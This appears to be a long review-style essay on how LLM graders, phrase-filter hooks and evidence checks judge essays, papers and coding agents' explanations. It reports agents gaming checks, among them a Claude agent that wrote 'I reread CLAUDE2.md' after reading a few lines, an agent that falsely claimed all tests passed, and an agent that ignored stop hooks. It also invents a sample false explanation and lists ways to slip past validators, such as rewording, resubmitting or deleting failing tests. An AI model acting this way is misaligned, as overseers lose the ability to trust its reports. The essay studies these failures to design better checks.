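A model that takes its criteria from a rubric also seems less likely to copy the graders' preference for length. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, the model's scores correlated with length less than the human scores did on the ASAP 2.0 essays (.39 versus .71), but more on the ELLIPSE essays (.33 versus .18).

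### One feature at a time

The most encouraging evidence comes from Walsh and Ivan, who tested a scorer for a situational judgment test. Such a test describes a problem and asks what the student would do. In one scenario, two friends leading a group project disagree about a strict schedule, and the student must say how they could have planned the work better with the group. The score, from 1 to 5, is meant to reflect skills such as collaboration, not writing quality.

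The scorer works in two steps. A language model first judges whether, or how well, the answer shows certain features. A regression then combines those judgments. An earlier paper on a related test, Walsh, Ivan and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs to identify features of personal and professional skills*, describes the first step in detail. The model receives the scenario, the questions, the answer and a description of a single feature, such as whether the answer considers the perspectives of everyone involved. It picks one of several levels, and the process repeats for the next feature. In its simplest form, the whole calculation is

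$$\text{score} = a + \sum_k w_k\, f_k(q, r)$$

where $f_k(q,r)$ is the level the model assigns to response $r$ to question $q$ on feature $k$, and $w_k$ is that feature's weight. This is e-rater's formula with judgments in place of counts. Walsh and Ivan used 26,571 answers that trained people had rated, from 910 students at six schools, to build the system.

They then altered 545 of the answers, chosen to cover all 30 questions and the full range of scores. The last column of the table gives Cohen's d, which is roughly the average change divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

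| Alteration | Average words | Average score | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 3.11 | |
| Add a second copy of the answer | 107.4 | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| State which skill the question tests | 61.6 | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Restate the scenario | 95.7 | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Add a stock sentence | 66.0 | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| Move the answer to another question on the same skill | 54.0 | 2.38 | −0.62 |
| Move the answer to a question on a different skill | 54.0 | 1.69 | −1.33 |

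Copying lowered scores by about 0.3 of a point here, though it had raised them by almost a point with DeBERTa. Restating the scenario made answers 77% longer but did not raise scores.

The choice of features could explain much of this. None of the features that Walsh and Ivan describe counts words, and repeating an answer doesn't add any perspectives to it. The people who rated the training answers may have favoured long ones, but the regression can only weight the features it has. DeBERTa learned from the whole text, so it could learn to reward length without anyone intending it. Showing the model the question probably matters too, because it can then recognise that a restated scenario adds nothing, or that an answer belongs to another question.

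But the separate features can't be the whole explanation, since Gemini resisted repetition without them. Walsh and Ivan also used GPT-5 models, which are far more capable than DeBERTa, and the answers they scored were short and measured something other than writing. To isolate the effect of the separate features, someone would have to ask the same GPT-5 model for a single overall score and see whether copying raised it.

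The stock sentence was "I would approach the situation in a respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner." It proposes no specific action, but a model that scores answers for signs of respect may well credit it. The average gain was only 0.17 of a point. The standard deviation of the scores fell from 1.17 to 1.02, whereas it stayed at about 1.15 in the two padding tests that had no effect, so the sentence probably raised low scores more than high ones. Walsh and Ivan tried only one such sentence and agree that stock phrases should be tested on their own and in combination.

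An agent could do the same by writing "I carefully verified the change and considered all edge cases." A judge that looks for signs of care might give credit for this sentence even if the agent had verified nothing.

Off-topic answers lost the most points, but answers moved to another question on the same skill still earned about two-thirds of their original points above the minimum. Only 13% of these got the lowest possible score, compared with 35% of answers moved to a question on a different skill. A student who memorised one good answer about collaboration might therefore do reasonably well on any question about that skill.

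The results also call for caution because both researchers work for Acuity Insights, which runs the test, and the test is mainly for low-stakes feedback. More importantly, they fixed every alteration in advance, so no student tried a sentence, looked at the score and tried a different one, as an agent could do with a validator. The results show that several familiar tricks fail against this system, but they don't show whether a persistent writer could find a new one that works.

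The scorer was fairly good at ignoring writing quality. Randomly changing up to 30% of the characters hardly affected the average score. Rewriting the answers in very simple English lowered the average to 2.89, and rewriting them in more complex English raised it to 3.22. The simplest versions were also about twelve words shorter, so they may have lost some content.

This result doesn't extend to language-model graders in general. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two models marked essays down for informal or non-native English, but that style affected grades far less in mathematics and programming, where an answer can be plainly right or wrong. Grading for specific facts may therefore be less affected by style than grading for overall quality.

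Some features, such as vagueness, are also hard to judge. Vagueness matters for explanation checks because many of the phrases a developer might ban are meant to catch vague text. In the 2025 study, two people judged 162 answers. One called 21% vague and the other 12%, and they often picked different answers. OpenAI's o4-mini called 43% vague. Agreement between the two people was 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. No model's agreement with them exceeded 0.2, even with more detailed instructions. Walsh and colleagues got much better results on whether students said they needed more information, but the researchers thought a keyword search might detect this just as well.

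### Empty answers and invented reasoning

A language model can also read more into an answer than the writer put there. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had the language model Qwen 2.5 grade short answers to school science questions. The model received the question, a reference answer and a list of possible grades, such as correct, partially correct and irrelevant. They then replaced students' answers with fixed texts that had no content or were written to persuade the grader. The model rejected more than 90% of these texts.

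The failures took two forms. In the first, the model supplied the missing answer. When the whole answer was the word "solution", the model gave full or partial credit 9.6% of the time. On a question about the masses of solutions in two cups, its response praised the student for explaining that the masses would be the same because the concentrations were, although the student's answer contained no such reasoning. GPT-4 had made a similar mistake in the medical-exam study. In the cups question, "solution" was also part of the topic, so it may have worked rather like a keyword.

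In the second kind of failure, the text contained praise for its own organisation and a claim that this deserved credit. The model rejected 95.2% of these answers but sometimes treated the praise as the student's commentary and gave partial credit. On a question about the function of a seed coat, the model marked an answer partially correct even though it noted that the answer didn't describe the function.

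These were obvious non-answers. The model did worse with more plausible ones, often marking real students' irrelevant answers as partially correct. The reference answer may have helped the model by giving it something to compare an answer with, but may also have hurt its scoring by letting it fill in what the answer left out. Someone checking an agent's explanation will rarely have a reference explanation.

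Deng and colleagues also tried grading each answer ten times and leaving it to a person if the grades disagreed too much. When the only grades were correct and incorrect, accuracy was 77.4% with the loosest limit on disagreement and 81.1% with the strictest, which sent about 14% of answers to people. This method catches answers that the model grades inconsistently, but not those it misreads the same way every time.

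Instructions placed in the answer can also mislead graders. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) examined this risk on Estonian trial exams.

### Rewriting for a model reviewer

Unlike the studies above, two studies of scientific papers let the writer revise a text in response to the grader's comments. Both used language models as writers and reviewers. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) gave a language model each of 60 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, along with a model-written review. A single automatic rewrite raised the model reviewers' scores by 0.45 points on average. They called this "paper laundering" because no new research had taken place.

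In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) doubted that the rewrites were purely cosmetic, because the instructions might have encouraged deeper changes. They ran a larger test on 984 papers submitted to language-technology conferences. In each of ten rounds, the model Qwen3.6-35B reviewed the paper and proposed one kind of edit to address the review. In a separate call, the same model checked that the edit was of a permitted type. The researchers compared the scores before and after the ten rounds, and had the model review the unedited papers ten times.

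| Editing | Score rose | Unchanged | Score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Superficial edits only | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| Instructions adapted from Baumann and colleagues | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Anything, including made-up results | 36% | 36% | 28% |

The abstract reports that 36% of papers scored higher after superficial edits, but the first row shows that more than a quarter scored higher without any editing, so the edits added only about nine percentage points. The effect was statistically clear but small (d = 0.20). It was larger for papers that the conference had rejected, 42% of which scored higher after editing, compared with 26% without it. The instructions adapted from Baumann and colleagues had no clear effect. That doesn't refute the earlier result, since the newer study used a different reviewer, removed the instructions most likely to cause deeper changes, and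 made piecemeal edits.

Most of the superficial edits clarified a point or reorganised the text. If the edits kept to the rules, the research behind each paper stayed the same and the higher scores came from presentation. Hatzel and colleagues leave open whether those scores were undeserved, because reorganising a paper can make it considerably better to read, and human reviewers care about that too. People would have to review both versions to settle this, and nobody has done so. The same model both edited and reviewed the papers, so the gains might not carry over to another reviewer.

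The first row also matters for explanation checks. If a judge's verdict on the same text varies, an agent can pass by resubmitting the text unchanged. If a poor explanation has a 20% chance of passing each time, its chance of passing at least once in five attempts is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). A developer can prevent this by storing the verdict on each text, but the agent could then change a word or two.

Verdicts also depend on which model does the judging. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve language models grade 2,377 essays from two collections. On the Brazilian exam's 1,000-point scale, the most lenient model's scores averaged 219 points higher than the harshest model's. All five version changes that Sunkavalli examined made the model harsher or more lenient, by up to 133 points. A pass mark set for one version may therefore be too strict or too lenient for the next.

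The most surprising result, in the last row of the table, is that permission to fabricate helped less than superficial editing did, because more papers lost points. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that safety training made the model less likely to invent evidence, or that the invented evidence was inconsistent with the rest of the paper. The first explanation is only partly convincing, because the most common edit in this setting was to describe additional experiments, whether or not anyone had performed them. A reviewer who has only the text may notice that a new result contradicts an old one, but can't find out whether the experiment took place.

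## Phrase filters and length floors on agent explanations

Some developers now attach length floors and phrase filters to coding agents. These checks analyze a text far less than a language model reviewer does, since the model at least processes the sentences. In that respect, they are closer to Edgenuity's keyword rule than to any modern essay scorer.

### How a hook sends a message back

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users attach hooks. A hook is usually a short script, which Claude Code runs automatically at a set point in a session, for instance before the agent edits a file. The hook that matters most for explanations is the Stop hook, which runs when the agent has finished its reply. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* sets out the sequence:

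1. Claude Code passes the text of the reply to the script.
2. The script either does nothing, in which case the turn ends, or returns a decision to block, with a reason.
3. After a block, the agent receives the reason as its next instruction and carries on.
4. When the agent finishes again, the script runs again. This time Claude Code also tells it that a hook has already sent the agent back.

The script's author decides what it checks. It may run the project's tests or only search the reply for a phrase.

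By default, hooks can send the agent back at most eight consecutive times. A ninth block has no effect, and the agent is allowed to stop. Any tool use sets this tally back to zero. An agent that only reworded a rejected explanation would therefore get its ninth version through, whatever it contained, unless the user had raised the limit.

Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* recommends scripts for fixed rules. For decisions that need judgement, it describes another type of hook, which asks a Claude model. Deciding whether an explanation is good surely needs judgement, so by that division a phrase list is the wrong tool. Developers use phrase lists anyway, probably because a script takes almost no compute to run.

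### One validator, three explanations

Suppose a user asks an agent to stop an online shop's payment form from charging some customers twice. The agent disables the Pay button after the first click, then runs the shop's 31 tests. One of them, a refund test, fails.

The user has attached a validator with three rules. An explanation must have at least 200 characters, it must contain the word "because", and it must not contain "should I continue". The table shows three explanations that the agent might write. (The whole example is invented.)

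| | Explanation | Characters | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and true | "The Pay button now turns off after one click. 30 of 31 tests pass; the refund test still fails." | 95 | Rejected |
| Padded and empty | "I made these changes because it was important to address the issue carefully and thoroughly. The updated code is cleaner, more robust and easier to maintain, and it follows best practices throughout the project." | 211 | Accepted |
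| Fluent and false | "The form charged customers twice because a second click sent a second request before the first had finished. The Pay button now turns off after one click. I ran the full test suite, and all 31 tests pass, including the refund test." | 231 | Accepted |

The validator rejects the only explanation that mentions the failing test. Changing the length floor wouldn't help, because the true explanation is the shortest, and any floor high enough to reject the empty explanation would reject it too.

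A rule like this can still get more detail from an agent that has more to report. After the rejection, the agent might add the cause of the fault to the start of its true explanation: "The form charged customers twice because a second click sent a second request before the first had finished." The result has 204 characters, passes, and is better than the first version. But its first two sentences are the same as those in the false explanation. The two differ only in what they claim about the tests, and no rule about length or wording can establish which claim is true.

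E-rater computes a weighted sum, but the validator requires an explanation to satisfy every rule and gives no credit for exceeding one. An agent therefore has no reason to write 2,000 characters of padding when a sentence or two is enough.

### What 173 firings can show

The best-documented phrase filter for agents came out of a complaint that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, filed in April 2026 as issue 42796 in Claude Code's public repository. She reported that the tool had become unusable for complex engineering. According to vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, her collaborator Ben Vanik had built a hook to catch some of the behaviour she described. Under the user name benvanik (2026), he published the script in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, along with an analysis of when it fired,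 which Claude wrote from his session logs.

The script searches each reply for 49 phrases, regardless of capitalization. At the first match, it stops the agent from finishing and sends a correction, which usually amounts to an order to keep working. The analysis reports that the script fired 173 times over 17 days in March, and divides these firings into five categories.

| What the agent was doing | Firings | Example |
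|---|---|---|
| Denying responsibility for a fault | 73 | "not caused by my changes" |
| Asking permission to go on | 40 | "should I continue?" |
| Stopping early | 18 | "good stopping point" |
| Calling a fault a known limitation | 14 | "future work" |
| Blaming the length of the session | 4 | "continue in a new session" |

These add up to 149, not 173, and a day-by-day log in the same analysis adds up to 176. The script may also have inflated the top category, because it checks for denials of responsibility first and stops at the first match. A reply that denied responsibility and then asked permission would count only as a denial.

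The analysis gives zero firings before 8 March and treats the jump after that as a sign that Claude had got worse. A heavier workload doesn't explain the jump, since other figures in the analysis imply about 14,400 file edits in the 23 days before that date and 14,900 in the 16 days from it. But each phrase went into the script after a specific incident, so before those incidents the script had few phrases to match, if it existed at all. A zero for that period is almost guaranteed, unless Vanik later ran the finished list over the old logs, which the analysis doesn't mention.

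The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort on 4 March and later named this as one of three changes behind a widely felt drop in quality. Anthropic also described a bug that left Claude with less and less memory of why it had chosen its approach. The firings may reflect a real decline, though reduced effort can't be the whole cause if Laurenzo was right that no effort setting removed the behaviour.

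Vanik's analysis suggests that Anthropic could monitor such counts across many users as an early warning, which seems a reasonable use for a phrase list. A sudden rise in "good stopping point" is worth investigating even if many of the matches are innocent, as long as nothing has taught the model to avoid the phrase in the meantime.

The count is much weaker evidence that the hook worked. After a block, the agent may finish the job, or it may write the same report without the banned words, and the log records one firing either way. According to the analysis, the script forced Claude to continue each time, but Claude can continue by writing just one more paragraph.

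To avoid an endless loop, the script doesn't check the text the second time the agent tries to stop in a turn, so the agent can repeat the banned phrase word for word and still get through. The block also doesn't hide the first reply. According to a comment in the script, the user has already seen that reply by the time the hook runs.

Vanik's session logs could show what happened after each firing, but the analysis doesn't include this. Someone would have to check whether the agent used any tools after the correction and whether the fault it had disowned was still there at the end.

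In a post on the forum Hacker News titled *Claude 4.7 is ignoring stop hooks*, a user described a hook that told the agent to run tests before stopping. The agent defended its earlier work instead, then wrote that it would follow the hooks from now on. A few turns later, it ignored the hook again.

### Honest uses of a banned phrase

The analysis counts all 173 firings as violations, but some of the replies may have been accurate. The script matches a phrase anywhere in a reply, regardless of context. "I fixed the existing bug you described" contains "existing bug", so it would trigger an instruction to investigate and fix the bug. In a project about web logins, "the token expires before the next session" would trigger an instruction to stop putting work off. ETS ran its BABEL detector on more than 430,000 real essays to count false alarms, and a developer could run a smaller check by reading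 a hundred blocked replies.

Vanik has a reason to ban denials of responsibility in its own projects. Their shared code passes all its tests before the agent starts, so the agent's changes are the most likely cause of any new failure. In a project with old faults, the same script would wrongly attribute some failures to the agent's work, and the agent would be under pressure to take back a true denial.

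Banning "should I continue" could do more damage. Suppose the agent working on the payment form finds 4,000 duplicate payment records. It writes that deleting them can't be undone, and asks, "Should I continue?" Most users would want that question. The script's answer is not to ask, and to continue if the task isn't done. (Claude Code's own permission prompts might still prevent the deletion, but they are separate from the hook.)

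*Prompt discipline is engineering infrastructure* (2026), an essay by a developer who maintains a similar list of suspect phrases, concedes that each has a legitimate use. "For now" is fine if it comes with a concrete next step, a named person and a date, but the same words are an evasion if they describe a permanent gap as temporary. The developer would rather review a false alarm than miss a shortcut.

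That preference is sensible for someone who reads every warning, but less so for a hook that blocks automatically, because the agent then has to deal with a mistaken block, most easily by choosing different words.

The essay also argues that agents told to avoid a phrase will find a synonym, such as "in the interim" for "for now". It gives no counts, but the claim is plausible, since a language model can easily reword a sentence. Phrases are also added to the list only after an agent has used them. In one release, three sub-agents (agents that each handle part of a larger job) reported that they had stalled with substantial progress. One had written 2,700 lines of code but left out an interface panel, a test file and the component meant to connect the rest. The developer discovered this by comparing the files with the request, and then added "stalled with substantial progress" to the list.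 A future report of being "nearly finished, with good results so far" won't match any phrase on it.

One of this developer's two kinds of hook blocks instructions on their way to a sub-agent. It once caught a "for now" that the developer had written. The developer rewrote the instructions and the sub-agent did the work properly, but according to the essay, nobody knows what it would have done with the original wording.

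The other hook scans the agent's final replies and only logs the matches. Logging has an advantage over blocking for measurement because the agent doesn't learn from a log entry which phrase to avoid, so the counts remain comparable from month to month. The developer loses some of this advantage by also listing the phrases in guidance that the agent uses.

Other developers try to reduce false alarms by enforcing fewer rules. *Anti Laziness Guard*, from skills.cat, blocks phrases it rates above 75% confidence and only lists those between 50% and 75%. This blocks fewer honest replies, but an agent can still use the ambiguous phrases, which best disguise a shortcut.

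Requiring a second condition is more promising. *Claude Code Stop Hooks as Behavioral Gates* (hexisteme, 2026) describes a hook meant to block replies that hand a decision back to the user, but not genuine questions. The hook looks for phrases such as "your call" and also checks whether the agent has made at least two tool calls. An agent that asks before doing any research probably needs the answer, while one that asks after reading the files may be avoiding a recommendation it could make.

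The second condition checks the action record rather than the wording, so it is harder to satisfy with a synonym. But the published script has a bug that makes its tool-call count always zero, so the hook never blocks anything. Developers should test a validator on text it ought to reject, because nothing gets blocked either when the validator is broken or when the agent behaves well.

Another of hexisteme's hooks targets agents that give in as soon as a user disagrees. It blocks a reply that concedes the point unless the reply contains a word such as "verified", "measured" or "source". An agent can satisfy this rule by writing "I verified this" without verifying anything. The search also matches parts of words, so a reply that mentions "resources" passes. Edgenuity's simpler rule had the same flaw, since a single keyword earned full marks.

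To prevent endless blocking, hexisteme recommends storing a fingerprint of each blocked reply and letting that reply through if the agent submits it again. An agent can therefore pass on its second attempt by changing nothing, but if it tries to improve its reply, the new version is checked.

None of these hooks changes the model. A correction in one session doesn't carry over to the next unless someone adds it to the agent's instructions, which may be partly why Vanik's hook kept firing. The effect could last if a developer used the same rules as a reward in training. A model trained on the 200-character validator would get the same reward for a real explanation as for a stock passage containing "because". The stock passage would pass on every task, so the model could easily learn to produce it.

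### A sentence the agent had to write

A rule can also require an exact sentence. In a forum post, *Claude’s malicious compliance and normalization of deviance*, a programmer describes a hook that periodically instructed Claude to reread a file of coding rules. The instruction grew stricter over several versions. By the end, Claude had to read the file in its first tool call, even if the text was already in its working memory, and then write exactly "I reread CLAUDE2.md".

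Claude made the tool call and wrote the sentence. But the file-reading tool has an option to limit how much text it returns, and in seven rereadings Claude read 30, 30, 15, 12, 5, 10 and 10 lines. The programmer says Claude skipped four-fifths of the file, and noticed only after Claude had broken one of the file's rules.

This is one user's anecdote, so it can't show how often agents behave this way. To help readers who don't program, the post also replaces the real coding rules with a story about a peanut allergy, which makes it hard to judge how much the unread lines mattered. One commenter pointed out that nobody had died and that the code might even have been better because the agent read less.

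When the programmer asked for an explanation, Claude replied, "I optimized against the check, not against the thing the check exists to verify." That fits the events, but Claude wrote it on request after the fact, so it deserves the same caution as any other agent's explanation. Claude also traced the habit to a time when the hook had fired twice in quick succession. Claude had read the whole file the first time, so reading it all again would have been pointless. If this is right, the first shortcut was harmless, but the check also accepted the harmful ones.

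Some commenters defended Claude. One argued that an agent must constantly triage its instructions, and an unexplained ALWAYS or MUST NOT looks like a rule from a manager who hasn't thought about it. This commenter would also have skimmed the first few lines, found no reason for the rule and skipped the rest. Another thought the only correct response to too many instructions was to tell the user and ask for the reasons behind some of them.

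The triage argument explains the skipped lines fairly well, but it is less convincing as a defence of the sentence, which any ordinary reader would take to mean that Claude had reread the file. The hook made this worse by prescribing the wording, because Claude couldn't both follow the rule and write that it had read only the first 30 lines. A rule requiring the number of lines would at least have allowed a true answer, which the programmer could have checked against the log.

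The programmer has since told Claude not to shorten its readings, explained what the hook is for, and asked it to grade its own compliance. These changes may well solve the problem, but because the programmer made them all at once, we won't know whether the explanation made the difference, which is what the commenters would predict.

### Text checks in FilingLoop

Text filters can work better where the forbidden content is easier to list. *FilingLoop* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that review and revise corporate filings, mostly from companies preparing to go public. After each batch of up to 16 tasks, a language model uses feedback on the scored tasks to rewrite the agents' guidance for later tasks. The new guidance should contain general procedures, not facts about particular companies or answers from past cases.

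A program checks each proposed version of the guidance before the agents receive it. The version must have the right format, name and role. It must not contain a known company name or identification number, a private file path, or a long passage copied word for word from the reference answers. If a version fails, the language model receives the error and can try again, up to three attempts in all. The recommended length is about 1,500 tokens (words or parts of words), but the program doesn't reject longer versions.

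These filters check guidance rather than explanations, and company names are easier to filter than vagueness. Each name is a fixed string, and a list can include all 96 companies in the study, whereas vague statements can be worded in too many ways to list. Unlike Claude Code, which stops blocking after eight blocks, FilingLoop discards a proposal after three failed attempts and keeps the old guidance, so the language model can't get a bad text accepted by failing the check repeatedly.

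Even so, Zhang and colleagues warn that the filters may miss paraphrased case information. One of their cases involves a company called Evolus and a payment of about $9.2 million that fell due on an approval. The filter should reject guidance that names Evolus, but it could pass an invented example such as "If about nine million dollars falls due on approval, ask for the exact terms", which repeats a fact from the case without the name. Zhang and colleagues also note that the grader's output can pass the system's mechanical checks, with a correct format and a genuine quotation, even when the judgement is wrong.

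Agents with evolving guidance met 28.0% of the requirements in the filing reviews, compared with 24.3% for agents whose guidance stayed fixed. The filters checked every update, so this comparison measures the value of the learned guidance, not of the filters. To test the filters, someone could plant paraphrased company facts in proposed guidance and count how many get through.

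## Checks that compare an explanation with the record

To find out whether all 31 tests in the payment example passed, a check needs evidence the agent didn't write, such as the project's files, a source document, a known answer or a fresh run of the tests. Developers have built checks on all of these, and some of these checks accept far more false explanations than others.

### A cited file must exist

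An agent that makes up its evidence may cite a file that doesn't exist, and a program can detect this without analysing the explanation. *MINDFORGE* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2027) uses such a check in a system that turns open-source command-line programs into training exercises for coding agents. An explorer agent first decides whether a program is suitable, for instance whether it does anything useful without the internet. The agent may only read the source code and documentation, and it has to cite files for its judgments. A validator rejects the result if a cited file is missing from the original project. Files created during the process don't count, so the agent can't cite a file it wrote itself.

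The validator runs twice. It runs first in the agent's sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can see the errors and correct them. It then runs outside the sandbox, where the agent can't interfere. The second result is final, so tampering with the first wouldn't help the agent.

This check rules out invented file names but little else. An agent could pass it by citing the README as evidence that a program works offline, even if the README lists an internet connection as a requirement. The check can also reject good work. Chen and colleagues tried the system on programs they already knew to be suitable. It accepted almost all of them, and the few failures came from formal errors such as invalid citations, not from wrong decisions.

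Citing a real file also doesn't prove that anyone has read it. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) addresses this problem in a model judge that decides whether an agent used stored notes. Code rejects the judge's answer unless the judge has opened each log step it cites and received the full text. A search result that shows only an excerpt doesn't count. If the judge hasn't read enough to decide, it must mark the point as undetermined.

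A similar rule would have caught the agent that wrote "I reread CLAUDE2.md" after reading only a few lines of the file. But Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the check shows only that the judge had the evidence, which the judge can still misinterpret.

### Quotations that must match their source

A program can also search a source for the exact words of a quotation. *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (Bako, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Airbnb that writes step-by-step guidance for customer-support staff. With each answer, the agent submits up to 15 quotations from the company's support articles. A script looks for each quotation in the cited article, ignoring differences in spacing and quotation-mark style, and rejects the whole answer if any quotation is missing.

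On 132 real cases, all 1,769 quotations were genuine, because the script would have rejected any that weren't. Bako and colleagues didn't log rejections, so we can't tell how many invented quotations, if any, the script stopped.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then judged whether a specialist could work out the approved procedure from the quotations alone. The answer was no in 22 cases, or one in six. The quotations in these cases were real, but when Bako and colleagues inspected the cases, they found that the procedure usually included a step that experienced staff know but the articles don't mention.

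The published script has other gaps. It compares only the quotations with the articles. The guidance that the staff will follow and the note on why each quotation matters just have to contain some text. A quotation needs only 15 characters, so "the reservation" would pass if the cited article contained those words, whatever the guidance was.

Exact matching can also reject genuine quotations. *GRACE* (2026), which checks quotations from Canadian statutes, reports that a language model often joined the opening of a provision to a later subparagraph and left out the text between them. Lawyers do this too, but a simple search would treat the result as invented. The GRACE program therefore accepts a quotation if each of its pieces appears word for word in the act. That seems fair, but it creates a new loophole, because the omitted text might include an exception, such as a clause beginning with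 "unless", that changes the provision's meaning.

*A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) reports the largest test of this kind, covering plants, aquatic species and exotic pets. A program searched the species descriptions for 5,427,588 quotations and found 90.12% of them. Many of the rest were probably not invented, because about 246,000 entries took their evidence from summary cards that the program didn't search, which could explain up to 46% of the failures. The paper also warns that verifying a quotation doesn't prove that it supports the recorded value or that the value is correct.

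Agents' explanations have the same problem. If the test log for the payment form contains "30 passed, 1 failed", an agent can quote "30 passed" as evidence that its work is finished. The quotation is exact and relevant, but it leaves out the failed test.

To catch this, a checker has to test whether the quotation supports the claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical answers, separately checks whether a claim has a citation, whether the quotation is exact, and whether it fully supports the claim. Suppose that 90 of 100 claims have a citation, 80 of those have an exact quotation, and in 60 of those the quotation fully supports the claim. A check that stopped at exact wording would accept 80 claims, of which 20 lack full support. Similarly, the instructions for legal citations in *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tell the model not to accept a case merely because it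 concerns the right area of law.

Some of this work can still be mechanical. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) requires a quoted figure for each side of a numerical comparison. If the claim names a year, the quotation must contain that year and no other year. Code works out the verdict from the accepted findings, and the model that writes the explanation can't change it. But a model still decides whether the quotations cover the whole claim, and it may fill in what they leave out, as GPT-4 did when it credited medical students with diagnoses they hadn't written.

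### Matching a reference answer

A checker that already has the right answer can compare the whole response with it. The Airbnb study isn't clear about whether its judge had such a reference. The main text says that GPT-4.1 found the agent's guidance equivalent to the approved guidance in 131 of 132 cases. According to the appendix, the judge received no approved guidance and assessed only the agent's version. If the appendix is right, the 131 verdicts are weaker evidence, because the judge had to decide what the correct procedure was.

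*Gaming the Answer Matcher* (Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily a writer can fool a model that does have a reference answer. Two language models answered 3,565 exam questions from the MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond collections without multiple-choice options, and four models compared their answers with the reference answers. This differs from scoring an essay against a rubric because the matcher only has to decide whether two answers agree.

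The answering models normally wrote three or four sentences. For the attacks, they received one of three instructions:

- write 10 to 15 sentences
- be vague, and include several answers if unsure
- put the best option first, contradict it later with the worst one, and present both as right (for this attack only, the models saw the options)

All three attacks mostly lowered the scores. This is reassuring about padding, which reliably raised scores in essay grading. It is less reassuring about vagueness, because the vague answers often left out the right answer. One question asked how the wavelengths emitted by a lithium ion compare with those of hydrogen. The normal answer said they were one-ninth as long, while the vague one said they were shorter by a factor "related to the square of the atomic number". Rejecting the vague answer doesn't show that a matcher can resist a trick, since the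 right answer is missing. The self-contradicting answers are a better test, because they were usually meant to include the right answer.

The table covers the vague answers to the GPQA questions. It gives the change in score as Cohen's d, so a positive number means the trick raised the score. Each range covers two answering models and two types of question.

| Matcher | Yes-or-no verdicts | Graded verdicts (0 to 1) |
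|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | −0.58 to −0.11 | −0.48 to 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.66 to −0.08 | −0.48 to 0.14 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.54 to 0.09 | −0.79 to 0.22 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.34 to 0.30 | −0.60 to 0.07 |

Gemma-2-2B, the smallest matcher, is the clearest exception. With yes-or-no verdicts, vagueness raised the scores it gave in three of four comparisons. It also accepted far too many answers in general, including every answer on some sets of questions. Khatore and colleagues describe Gemma as the only exception, but the table shows small gains for the other matchers too. Each comparison used only about 100 questions, so most of those gains could easily be chance.

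Khatore and colleagues conclude that yes-or-no verdicts are harder to game than graded ones. At most 9% of the vague answers turned a "no" into a "yes", while 13 to 49% of them raised a graded score. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because even a small rise in a graded score, such as from 0.3 to 0.4, counts as a success. Judged by effect size, yes-or-no verdicts were consistently harder to game only for GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B. The four comparisons split evenly for Qwen3-4B, and graded verdicts were harder to game in all four for Gemma. Developers would therefore benefit from trying both kinds of verdict with the matcher they plan to use.

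The attacks also didn't adapt. Each used the same instructions for every question, and no model saw its score and tried again.

### Consulting the log and running the tests again

An agent's action record can supply reference answers to particular questions, even though nobody writes a reference explanation for every task the agent carries out. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) sorts claims about a run by the evidence that would settle them. A program can confirm that an agent called a certain tool by looking at the cited log entries, but it has to go through every recorded call to confirm that the agent never called it. Claims that no mechanical check covers go to a model.

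*AgentSWE* (2026), a study of coding agents that build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with their logs, the files they delivered and the feedback they had received. It counted a report as unsupported only if these records contradicted it. All nine unsupported reports claimed that the work was complete, while the records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. In four cases, the agent had vouched for code that never ran in its final form. Someone with time to check only a few reports should therefore start with those that claim success.

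The log may not be enough either. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a verifier that inspects the computer itself after the agent has finished. In one run, the user wanted one video, but the agent recorded three clips. Two other verifiers accepted the result, while the VeriCUA verifier found the three clips in the app's storage.

If an agent claims that the tests pass, the obvious check is to run them. In *The Stop Hook That Won’t Let Claude Lie to You*, the programmer codingwithroby recounts that Claude once said a feature was finished and the tests passed, when it hadn't run them all and one failed. The post recommends a Stop hook, a script that runs the project's tests and sends the agent back if any fail. The agent can't get past the script by rewording its reply, because the script never examines the reply.

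That also means the hook doesn't check whether the explanation is true. In the payment example, it would send back both the honest agent that reported the failing refund test and the one that denied it. This is sensible if the user wants the test fixed, but it doesn't help someone who needs an accurate account of what went wrong.

Like Vanik's phrase filter, the published script skips its check if a hook has already sent the agent back, so an agent that can't fix the refund test can get past the check by stopping twice. Removing that exception would make the check stricter, but an agent might then work on an impossible problem for a long time.

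As codingwithroby points out, the hook can't detect bad tests. An agent could even delete the refund test, and the 30 remaining tests would all pass. A developer can prevent this trick by running a copy of the tests that the agent can't edit.

Chen and colleagues take a similar precaution when their system compiles programs. An agent writes a script that builds the program, and the system runs the script on a fresh copy of the source code that the agent cannot access. Anything the agent installed by hand is missing there, so a script that relies on it fails. The system then runs the same commands on both builds and requires identical output. Of the 1,206 programs that passed the first screening, 1,002 were also built and packaged successfully.

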